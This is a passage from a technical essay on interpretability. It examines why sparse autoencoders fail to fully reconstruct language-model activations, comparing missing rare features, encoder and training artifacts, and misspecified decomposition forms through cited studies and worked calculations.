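Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the best-known argument for this view in a note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in Anthropic's model Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Claude could also identify Olah, though his team was a long way from finding a feature for him. He suspected there might be even rarer features for things the model had memorised.

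*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes a more direct count. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in an SAE with 34 million entries.

Olah called the missing features "dark matter", after the matter that astronomers can't observe directly but can detect by its influence. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that picks out the brightest stars first. Engels and colleagues later used the phrase more broadly, for the whole remainder.

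Olah thought that features below some frequency might never be found, because the resources needed to find them rise so steeply as they get rarer. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate from Anthropic's work that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens may need an SAE with a billion features. For a 70-billion-parameter model with activations of 8,192 numbers, such an SAE would have about 16 trillion weights, over 200 times as many as the model. Training data is also a problem, because the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used to train its largest SAE for GPT-4 would contain such a concept only about 40 times. Even if an SAE learned the feature, researchers might not notice, because they usually class a feature as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens, which a one-in-a-billion feature nearly always would. Olah left open whether someone could find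 a far more efficient kind of dictionary learning.

The weak step in his argument is inferring how many features a model has from the facts it stores. A model could represent a café by combining features for cafés, the neighbourhood and the words in the café's name, and store facts about the café in the weights that respond to that combination. A hundred features can be combined three at a time in 161,700 ways. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes rough estimates of 8.5 million, 67 million and 500 million features for a 70-billion-parameter model, each based on a different assumption about what limits the number. All three are below Olah's figure, but if either of the higher two is right, most features are still undiscovered.

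### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show what the view implies for the size of the remainder. In the simplest version of their model, every feature is either on or off, all features have size 1 and lie at right angles, and the i-th most common one appears on a fraction p(i) of tokens. An SAE with room for N features does best by learning the N most common. Each missing feature adds 1 to the squared error whenever it appears, so the average error is

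E(N) = p(N+1) + p(N+2) + p(N+3) + …

If p(i) is proportional to i^−(1+α) for some positive α, this sum is roughly proportional to N^−α. The error then follows a power law and approaches zero as the dictionary grows.

The view only works if α is small. A missing feature for one café can't explain what an SAE misses in a sentence about tax law, and SAEs leave a remainder on practically every token. For missing features to explain this, rare features must be so numerous that most tokens contain some of them. Features beyond the 13 millionth would account for only about 0.02% of the total if α = 0.5, but about 18% if α = 0.1, which is similar to many real remainders. At α = 0.1, however, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many features. So if missing features do explain a large remainder, brute force is unlikely to find most of them. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might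 match the exponents in scaling laws for language models, which range from 0.07 to 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured the actual curve at OpenAI. They trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted this formula for the FVU with n features in the dictionary and k active at a time:

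L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32 it simplifies to

L(n) ≈ 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.20

The first term is the power law expected under this view, and its exponent is within the speculative range for α. The view also fits their finding that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, since larger models presumably represent more concepts. The 0.20 is harder to explain under this view.

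### The constant that does not fall

The formula gives the following values for 32 active features. The lower two rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train their 16-million-feature SAE to convergence.

| Features in the dictionary | Part that falls | Constant | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
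| 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The main objection to this view is that if the remainder consisted only of missing features, the error would approach zero as the dictionary grew, but the formula levels off at a fifth of the variance. Growing the dictionary a hundredfold beyond 16.8 million features, as Olah's estimate would require, would remove only about a sixth of the error. Allowing more active features hardly helps, since the formula's constant is still 0.18 at k = 128.

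Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant, but including one substantially improved the fit to their data. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a dictionary of any size can hardly reduce. One way to investigate this, discussed in a later section, is to test whether the remainder is a linear or a nonlinear function of the activation.

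A defender of the view can reply that the constant is an extrapolation. It can't hold for a dictionary of unlimited size, which could include a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one with a single feature. Gao and colleagues make this point too, and add that such a dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The size of the constant is also uncertain, as Gao and colleagues got 0.09 when they fitted the error against training compute instead of dictionary size.

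The constant could also consist of features. Suppose a model has ten billion features for memorised facts, all about equally rare. An SAE that grows from 100,000 to 16 million features could learn at most 0.16% of them, so their contribution to the error would look flat over the whole range, and a scaling curve couldn't distinguish them from noise. The view is therefore compatible with a flat curve, but this makes it very hard to refute with scaling curves, because one can always attribute a flat stretch to even rarer features.

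The falling term is also ambiguous, because a smooth decline does not establish that larger dictionaries are finding rarer concepts. Some concepts, like the time of day, may vary continuously and occupy a curved surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep lowering its error on a common manifold by adding entries that each cover a small patch. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with one such manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million distinct features, yet the error still followed a power law. But when they let the strength of the synthetic features vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped adding entries early. They leave open which case describes real SAEs.

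More training data won't settle whether the remainder is undiscovered features either. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that, after a short early phase, training on fresh activations is hardly better than replaying old ones. We would expect this if a dictionary of fixed size fills up with common features and has no room for the rare ones in new text, but also if no dictionary can learn the remainder.

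### Training new dictionaries on what is left

Researchers have also tried to recover missing features directly. If the view is right, a dictionary specialised for one subject should include features that a general dictionary had no room for, without needing a billion entries.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and froze it. They then trained a small second SAE, with 1,024 features and about five active per token, to predict the first one's remainder on a single type of text. The combined reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. For comparison, they also retrained the whole original SAE on the same text.

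| Text | Unexplained by the original SAE | With the second SAE added | After full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 16.3% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 15.0% |

The second SAE recovered up to half of the remainder, and much of what it found seems meaningful. For example, one of its chemistry features is for oxygen in chemical contexts, while the nearest match in the original dictionary is for numerical thresholds. A language model used descriptions of the features to judge which passages would activate them, and scored 0.75 on average for the new chemistry features and 0.67 for a sample of the original ones. This is good evidence that part of the remainder consists of missing features.

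But the original SAE also left 28.1% unexplained on the ordinary web text it was made for. For chemistry and Russian, the second SAE reduced the remainder only to about that level. It mostly removed the extra error caused by unfamiliar text, and left most of the remainder that exists on familiar text. Raising the number of active features in the second SAE from 5 to 50 lowered the unexplained share for UN debates only from 22.6% to 20.2%. Full retraining reduced the remainder further, but it made the SAE unsuitable for general use because about half of the variance in ordinary text was left unexplained.

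O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models entirely on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than general SAEs from the public Gemma Scope suite. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the sense of taste, whereas the features the researchers list from a general SAE on the same kind of text include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The researchers conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their results do not support such a strong claim, because their SAEs still left a remainder, and a larger share of it was nonlinear than with the general SAEs.

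Specialised features can matter even when they hardly change the average error. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it relied heavily on gender. They deleted the features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. With a general SAE, accuracy for the worst-served group was 76.0%. With an SAE specialised on biographies it was 88.5%. The specialised SAE used 908 features where the general one had used 602, and the extra features accounted for some of what had been in the error nodes. (Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly closed the gap, at 89.0% and 89.5%.)

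The same researchers also changed the training loss. An ordinary SAE minimises the average loss, so it gains little from learning a rare concept. They replaced the average with

(1/t) · log(average of exp(t · loss))

which approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. In a tiny model of children's stories, this lowered the error on rare words at the cost of a slightly higher average error. A safety researcher might well accept that trade, because a dangerous behaviour may be rare. O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar case, in which SAEs trained on general text failed to capture a chat model's refusals but SAEs trained on chats succeeded. All these methods depend on having examples of the subject, however, so they are less useful against a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

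Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained eight SAEs in sequence on general text rather than text on a chosen subject, each on what the previous ones left unexplained. For Gemma 2 2B, the eight together explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of features. Their features were also more consistent across repeated training runs, with an average similarity of 0.58 compared with 0.27 for the single SAE.

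A remainder of 0.5% is not enough to confirm the view, because each added SAE brings its own set of active features, and with enough of them one can reconstruct almost any vector. The late features also have to mean something. Gadgil and colleagues found that the ensemble's features were on average about as interpretable as those of the single large SAE, but they didn't report a separate score for the last SAE. Their examples from it are mixed. In Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a feature for programming in general and the last had one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java", which fits the progression from common to rare that Olah described. The example from the last SAE for Gemma is a feature for "specific numerical references" together with words about documentation, permissions and experiments, which looks more like a mix of unrelated things than a rare concept.

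### What should be true if the view is right

If missing features make up most of the remainder, the remainder should be larger on text about obscure subjects than on routine text, and similar across passages about the same obscure subject. Running a model without its remainder should damage its knowledge of obscure subjects, such as individual coffee shops, much more than its grammar. Features that researchers recover from the remainder should reappear when they retrain from a different random start, and should be interpretable on new text.

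The most demanding test is a subject narrow enough for a dictionary to cover completely. If the view is right, the error on that subject should fall towards zero as the dictionary grows, with the number of active features held fixed. The fully retrained SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues still left 15–17% unexplained. This counts against the view, but not decisively, because chemistry and Russian are not narrow subjects and a larger dictionary might have done better. Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by building an artificial model whose features they know in advance. If an SAE with room for all of those features still leaves a substantial remainder, missing features can't be the whole explanation.

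## The view that the remainder is produced by the tool

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a test of SAEs on artificial data built from 50 to 200 known features, with three to ten active at a time. The SAEs recovered the features much less accurately than slower algorithms did, even where exact recovery was mathematically possible.

If the same thing happens in real models, much of the remainder is error that the SAE introduces. The dictionary may already contain the right feature, but the SAE gives it the wrong strength, fails to activate it, or has merged it with another one. Flawed price indexes in the accounts likewise produced part of the productivity residual.

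### Shrinkage

Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. It lowers each strength by λ/2 even when the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, and in that case the remainder consists entirely of parts of features that the SAE has already found. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.5, and the squared error of 0.25 is about 3% of the feature's squared strength. A feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.5, and the same error is 25% of its squared strength.

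Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) largely solved this problem in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In their Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines which features are active and another estimates their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first part. Its reconstructions had almost no systematic bias in size, whereas those of ordinary SAEs were too small, and more so as λ rose. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Scaling up the output of an ordinary SAE was not enough, because the penalty had also distorted the directions the SAE learned.

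Shrinkage was a fault of early SAEs, but it probably explains little of the remainder in current ones, most of which don't use an L1 penalty. Engels and colleagues still found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but missing features could explain this without shrinkage. An SAE that omits features that account for 19% of the squared length and gets the rest exactly right also produces a vector 10% shorter, since √0.81 = 0.9.

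### An encoder too simple to pick the best features

An SAE's encoder computes each feature's strength from one weighted sum of the activation, so it can't properly allow for the other features that are active. Consider three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If d₁ is active with strength 2 and d₂ with strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). An encoder that measures how far the activation points along each of the three features gets 1.5, 0 and −1.5. It sets the negative value to zero and outputs only d₁, with strength 1.5. The remainder is (0, 0.87), which is 25% of the activation's squared length, even though the dictionary is perfect.

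Different weights would not solve the problem. If the activation is (x₁, x₂), the correct strength of d₁ is x₁ + 0.58x₂ when d₂ is also active, but x₁ − 0.58x₂ when d₃ is. A single weighted sum followed by a cut-off can't equal both. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove more generally that such an encoder can't always find the correct strengths when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, even under conditions where another algorithm could. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder saves time by applying one learned rule to every activation instead of solving each one separately.

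Orthogonal matching pursuit does solve each activation separately. It picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. After every pick it recalculates the strengths of all the features chosen so far. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this method with the trained encoder on the same frozen dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Using matching pursuit instead of the encoder raised loss recovered by 0.073 and 0.118 with dictionaries compressed so heavily that each feature could use only 7 of the activation's 2,048 numbers. With small ordinary dictionaries, the gain was only 0.003 to 0.007. However, these small dictionaries had fewer features than the activation has dimensions, so their features had little need to overlap and the encoder had an easy task. Matching pursuit was also slower,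 processing about 13,000 tokens a second compared with the encoder's 1.8 million.

Results for full-sized dictionaries are also modest. Engels and colleagues reduced the FVU of Gemma Scope SAEs by only 3–5% with a similar method. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE for GPT-2 with an extra layer in its encoder, which lowered the unexplained share from 6.1% to 5.5% and the average number of active features from 36 to 31. Its features were also easier to interpret. A language model given descriptions of them predicted when they would be active with a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE.

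A better encoder may achieve little because the dictionary is also wrong. An SAE learns its dictionary together with its encoder, so a weak encoder can lead to bad features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, replacing the encoder with an iterative algorithm did not close the gap when the SAE's dictionary was kept, but the same algorithm did much better when it learned its own dictionary. The tool is still at fault in that case, but replacing an existing SAE's encoder isn't enough to repair it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews several attempts to improve encoders and finds that the benefit depends on the task. Better reconstruction doesn't always come with features that are more useful for detecting or changing a model's behaviour.

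### Absorption and splitting

Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Whenever the "short" feature is active, the "begins with S" feature is too. An SAE can therefore represent the word with one active feature instead of two, by adding the "begins with S" direction to its "short" feature and leaving the "begins with S" feature off. Researchers call this absorption.

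If the two features always had equal strength, absorption would leave no remainder and the FVU would be zero, but a researcher watching the "begins with S" feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "short". A remainder appears when the strengths vary. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and have strengths of 2 and 1 on some token. The merged entry points equally along both, so its best fit is 1.5 and 1.5. The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is 10% of the total squared strength of 5. Two separate features would leave no error but would require one more active feature. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, the merged entry gives a lower loss on this token whenever λ is above 0.5.

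In splitting, several narrower features, such as "algebra" and "geometry", replace one general feature, such as "mathematics". Engels and colleagues cite work by Bart Bussmann and others, who found that larger SAEs learn both new features and finer versions of old ones. So a feature that appears only in a larger SAE does not always represent a new concept.

Split features can also crowd out others. Suppose an SAE can use only two features on a token that contains concept A with strength 3 and an unrelated concept B with strength 1. Its dictionary has one entry for B and two for A, which lie 10 degrees to either side of A's direction on this token. Using one entry for A and the entry for B would leave a squared error of 9 × sin²(10°) ≈ 0.27, about 3% of the total of 10 (3² + 1²). But each entry for A scores about 2.95 and the entry for B scores 1, so an encoder that keeps the two highest scores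 picks both entries for A. Even with the best possible strengths for those two entries, the squared error is then 1, 10% of the total, and the whole remainder is B, which the dictionary already contains.

### Gurnee's experiment

These examples show how an SAE could produce a remainder, but not how harmful such errors are in a real model. In a March 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size.

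Gurnee used public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and ran the model on 2 million tokens, in passages of 128. At one layer at a time, he replaced every activation x with its reconstruction SAE(x). In a separate run he replaced x with a random point exactly as far from x as the reconstruction was. He measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities, from P to Q, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

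KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. The reconstruction also increased the model's loss about 2 to 4 times as much as the random point did.

He then tested several explanations. Shrinkage was not responsible, because shortening the original activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect. Compounding errors across tokens could not fully explain the result either, because the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as a random point when he replaced the activation at a single token. He also compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, and found that some did about as much damage as the random points while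 others did far more. In SAEs for the output of the attention mechanism, reconstructions did only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as random points.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that shrinking the remainder might not make reconstructions more faithful. This fits the view that the tool produces the remainder, since a flawed training objective would cause systematic errors. But missing features could have the same effect, because removing something the model uses should do more damage than a random change. If missing rare features were the cause, one might expect this gap in damage to be larger on rare tokens, but Gurnee found no correlation between the gap and token frequency. This is weak evidence against the missing-features explanation, because common words can express a rare concept.

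### The dispute over the baseline

Gurnee suggested that his own comparison may be flawed because activations do not spread evenly in all directions. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. Half of a random step's squared length then falls in dimensions that have no effect. For small steps, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a step of the same length within the 500 useful dimensions would produce twice the KL divergence. If the model used only 250 dimensions, it would produce four times as much. This could explain almost all of Gurnee's gap, even if SAE errors were no worse than other errors in the directions that matter.

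Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found evidence that the choice of direction matters. They moved activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small by increasing amounts. Real activations were surrounded by a plateau where the output barely changed, which in one example lasted until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance had no such plateau. A step from one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than a step in a random direction, and steps that were equally likely to go in any direction had the least effect. Gurnee had used this last kind as his baseline. But Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE reconstructions.

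Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did test them, after correcting a mistake in the earlier work. A step from x towards another activation y has the direction y − x, so it partly deletes x, which is especially damaging. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, y − z, which doesn't remove x. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of features, so it is still a realistic direction.

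Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with his original baseline, but the gap mostly closed with the new one. At layer 6, the reconstruction and the new baseline did nearly the same damage, though the match varied considerably between layers. Later papers, including one by Engels and colleagues, slightly overstate this result when they report that the effect disappears.

The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but it does not show that the reconstructions are good. We would hope that a tool that keeps the important parts of an activation does less damage than a step along the difference between two unrelated activations, since that difference has nothing to do with the text at hand. The correction also does not show where the remainder comes from, because missing features and badly estimated ones can both produce errors in realistic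 directions.

### Newer SAEs and repairs

Researchers do not seem to have repeated Gurnee's comparison on SAEs from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether these SAEs still show the gap he found. The gap probably depends on how the SAE was trained. Lee and Heimersheim also tested "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Small and moderate steps along the errors of these SAEs did much less damage than steps along the new baseline. The reconstructions in *ScopeSAE* improve the model's loss, which is further evidence that substituting reconstructions for activations need not do damage by that measure.

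Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE unchanged and trained small corrections to the layers after it, so that the model's predictions with the reconstruction came closer to its original predictions. This removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss caused by the reconstruction for Gemma Scope SAEs. The SAE left the same remainder as before, so a large part of that loss must have depended on how the later layers responded to the reconstruction.

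In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) corrected the SAE rather than the model. He trained it in the usual way and then, for the last 25 million tokens, also penalised changes in the model's predictions. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss. Correcting the model and correcting the SAE helped by similar amounts, but doing both was hardly better than doing one, so Karvonen infers that they fix the same easily correctable error. A rank-2 correction to the SAE, which can adjust its weights in only two independent directions, achieved more than half of the benefit. Such a small correction seems unlikely to make up for millions of missing features.

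This is the best evidence that the tool causes much of the damage. It is weaker evidence about the remainder itself, because the damage can shrink while the remainder stays the same size. Roughly half or more of the extra loss remained after these repairs. Reducing the loss also did not reliably improve the features, since Karvonen's SAEs scored better on some tests of usefulness and worse on others.

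### Unnatural inputs

A reconstruction may also do damage simply because it is unlike anything the later layers received in training. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether sums of SAE features behave like real activations. Arbitrary sums did not, and sums that imitated the statistics and geometry of real activations came closer but still lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. A reconstruction is also a sum of SAE features, although the encoder chooses them to match a particular activation.

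Suppose an auditor replaces a model's activations with reconstructions and the model stops refusing harmful requests. The remainder may have carried information that the model needs in order to refuse. Or the later layers may have malfunctioned on an unfamiliar input, in which case many other changes of the same size would also have stopped the refusals. The auditor can check by moving the original activations the same distance in the direction of the difference between two unrelated activations. If the model stops refusing again, the original result is weak evidence that the remainder carried anything specific to refusal. If the model still refuses, it becomes more likely that the refusals stopped because information in the remainder was missing. The auditor could also retrain the later layers briefly, as Chen and colleagues did, and see whether the refusals return. This check is harder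 to interpret because the retrained layers may have learned to infer the missing information from the rest of the reconstruction.

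## The view that the decomposition has the wrong form

An SAE that contains every direction a model uses, with an encoder that always picks the best ones, would still leave a large remainder if activations are not sparse sums of single directions. Economists call this kind of fault misspecification, and critics of the production function raised the same objection when they argued that no real economy has one.

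*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The essay accepts the weak claim as well supported but argues that the strong one is probably false. Finding more features represented as directions, however many, supports only the weak claim.

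One of the essay's examples is a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features are enough, but a large SAE may learn nine, one for each combination such as "red circle", which would hide that the model treats colour and shape separately. The essay also questions whether everything a model knows has a feature. A chess player may always move knights legally because of many separate habits, with no part that represents the rule. This is another reason to doubt Olah's estimate of a billion features.

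### Components that are active on every token

An SAE works well for features that are usually off. But a model may also represent quantities that always have some value, such as how far into the text a token is. Suppose it represents 24 of these, each along its own direction. An SAE with 50 active features must then use 24 of them for these quantities at every token, which leaves 26 for everything else. A sparse sum can express such dense components, but only by making the remainder larger elsewhere.

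Trained SAEs contain some features that are active on a large share of tokens. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (ICML 2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues tested whether SAEs use these features to approximate a dense component. They added a small linear channel alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The channel compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, without any sparsity. The number of these frequently active features fell by up to 84%, and the remaining features became better at detecting concepts at the same level of sparsity.

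The researchers then removed different things from the activation.

| Removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The channel's 24-dimensional component | Loss rises 7.5-fold |
| The 24 directions of greatest variance, which span nearly the same space | Loss rises 2.8-fold |
| The 787 sparse features best aligned with the component | Loss rises 2.9-fold |
| The component, in a test of recognising the topic of exam questions | Accuracy falls from 98.7% to chance |
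| 2,048 topic-related sparse features, in the same test | Accuracy hardly changes |

The topic test is better evidence than the loss figures that the component carries information about the text. Language models usually have a loss of 2 to 3 on ordinary text, so a 7.5-fold rise in loss makes the model worse than one that guesses uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, which would have a loss of about 12.5. The component includes the extreme values that steer attention, and deleting those may simply break the model.

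None of these figures measures how much of an ordinary SAE's remainder comes from dense components. Delisle and Tan measured this for the single direction with the most variance. They removed it, trained the SAE on the rest, and then added it back. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained share outside that direction fell by about a third, from 33% to 22%. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features at least partly to represent this direction. But in the other models the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%, so most of the remainder must have another source.

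### Variation spread over many directions

A behaviour like reasoning may involve thousands of directions at once, each only slightly active. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved that a sparse code loses most of such a pattern. They model an activation as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a cue, such as a direction for the word "wait", which often appears when a model reconsiders. The vector g stands for everything else about the reasoning. It has k − 1 independent random coordinates along directions at right angles to one another and to v₁. Each coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(k − 1), so the average squared length of g is 1. The dictionary is perfect, since it contains exactly these k directions, and the code keeps the K largest entries. The expected share of g's squared length that the code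 recovers is then at most

K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

This happens because no coordinate dominates the total. Each holds 1/(k − 1) of it on average, and the largest exceeds that average only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of k. If K stays fixed while k grows, the recovered share goes to zero.

With 50 active entries and 4,000 directions, at most 25% of the distributed part survives, and a direct calculation gives about 10%. The cue survives in full as long as its strength is more than about 4% of b. An SAE can therefore keep a weak cue and lose nine tenths of the behaviour that goes with it. The L1 penalty of early SAEs removes even more of the distributed part. With λ at a tenth of b, less than 0.2% of it survives, while the cue loses only λ/2.

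A larger dictionary would not help much. By a rough calculation, choosing 50 from a million random directions would recover about 20% instead of 10%. Of the structures discussed here, this one comes closest to being impossible to express as a sparse sum of any practical size.

Ma and colleagues also looked for real features that behave like the cue. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of them. For each of the others, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

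This fits the theorem but doesn't establish that real reasoning is spread evenly over thousands of directions. The information could also be in groups of features, none of which tracks reasoning alone. One would also model noise with independent random coordinates of equal size. Either noise or a distributed behaviour could produce the constant in OpenAI's scaling curve, the fifth of the variance that did not shrink as dictionaries grew.

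### Curves and surfaces

Language models seem to represent the days of the week as a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the days arranged around a loop in Llama-3.1-8B, and colours on a curved surface with hue and lightness as its dimensions. Gradually moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

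A sparse sum can reproduce such a curve in two ways. A few features can span the flat space that contains the curve, all active together in varying proportions, or many features can each cover a short stretch of it, as in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues. If eight features sit evenly around a circle and one is active at a time, the average squared error is about 5%. With 80 features it is about 0.05%, so curves like this can't explain a large remainder in a dictionary of a million features.

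Tiling error could remain large on higher-dimensional surfaces even with many features. Reducing it a hundredfold takes ten times as many features on a curve but ten billion times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. An SAE could avoid this by using features that span the flat space containing the surface, but only if enough of them can be active at once.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, but they object that it scatters the geometry over features that make little sense individually. They trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes and found that a compact group of features captured each shape best when about four were active. With fewer, the shapes were split among unrelated groups, and with more, some of the features were redundant. Real SAEs mostly fell in between. This scattering may explain why changing one feature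 often fails to steer a model, since the change pushes the activation off the curve. But the problem lies in how researchers interpret the explained part, and it can occur even when the remainder is close to zero.

### Features built up over several layers

Several layers of a model can also build a feature together, each adding a little of the same direction. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. Suppose four successive MLPs each add 0.5, giving a feature of strength 2 in the residual stream, and each active feature adds 0.5 to the training loss of an SAE or transcoder. Omitting the feature would add 4 to the squared error of an SAE after the fourth layer, so the SAE keeps it. Omitting it from a transcoder for any one of the MLPs adds only 0.25, so every transcoder has a lower loss without it. The four remainders all point the same way, so a replacement model that uses these transcoders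 lacks the whole feature.

A cross-layer transcoder could solve this, because one feature can write to all four layers and remove a total squared error of 1 for a penalty of 0.5. However, its connections between layers may not match what the model does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

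There is some evidence that layers should not be treated separately. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the part of the remainder that no linear function of the activation predicts. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more than a better search for active features did.

Much of an activation is information that the residual stream carries forward from earlier layers. In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from one chosen layer to the next, and trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map missed. They rebuilt the later activation by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output.

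In Pythia-1.4B, these "ReSAEs" explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. Yet they preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced four layers at once and gave each SAE the original model's activations. When each SAE instead received activations already altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs preserved predictions better with very few active features, and ReSAEs did so with 160 or more. In Gemma-2-9B, under the same harder condition, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 and ordinary SAEs by 1.59 to 2.37.

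So a larger remainder can do less damage if its contents matter less to the model's predictions. But even a rise of 0.74 in loss halves the typical probability of the correct token, and ReSAEs were usually worse at removing an unwanted association from a classifier. The experiment also doesn't directly test for features built up in small steps. The map accounts for what earlier layers have written, but a small addition at the next layer is as easy to miss as before.

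### Transcoder features that are single neurons

Transcoders rest on the assumption that an MLP's own neurons are poor units of explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) casts doubt on this. It searched 13 public transcoders for features that read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron. These "neuron features" are a minority of each dictionary, but they account for about half of all feature activity in late layers. In Gemma models, their share of that activity rises from 58% at one billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion.

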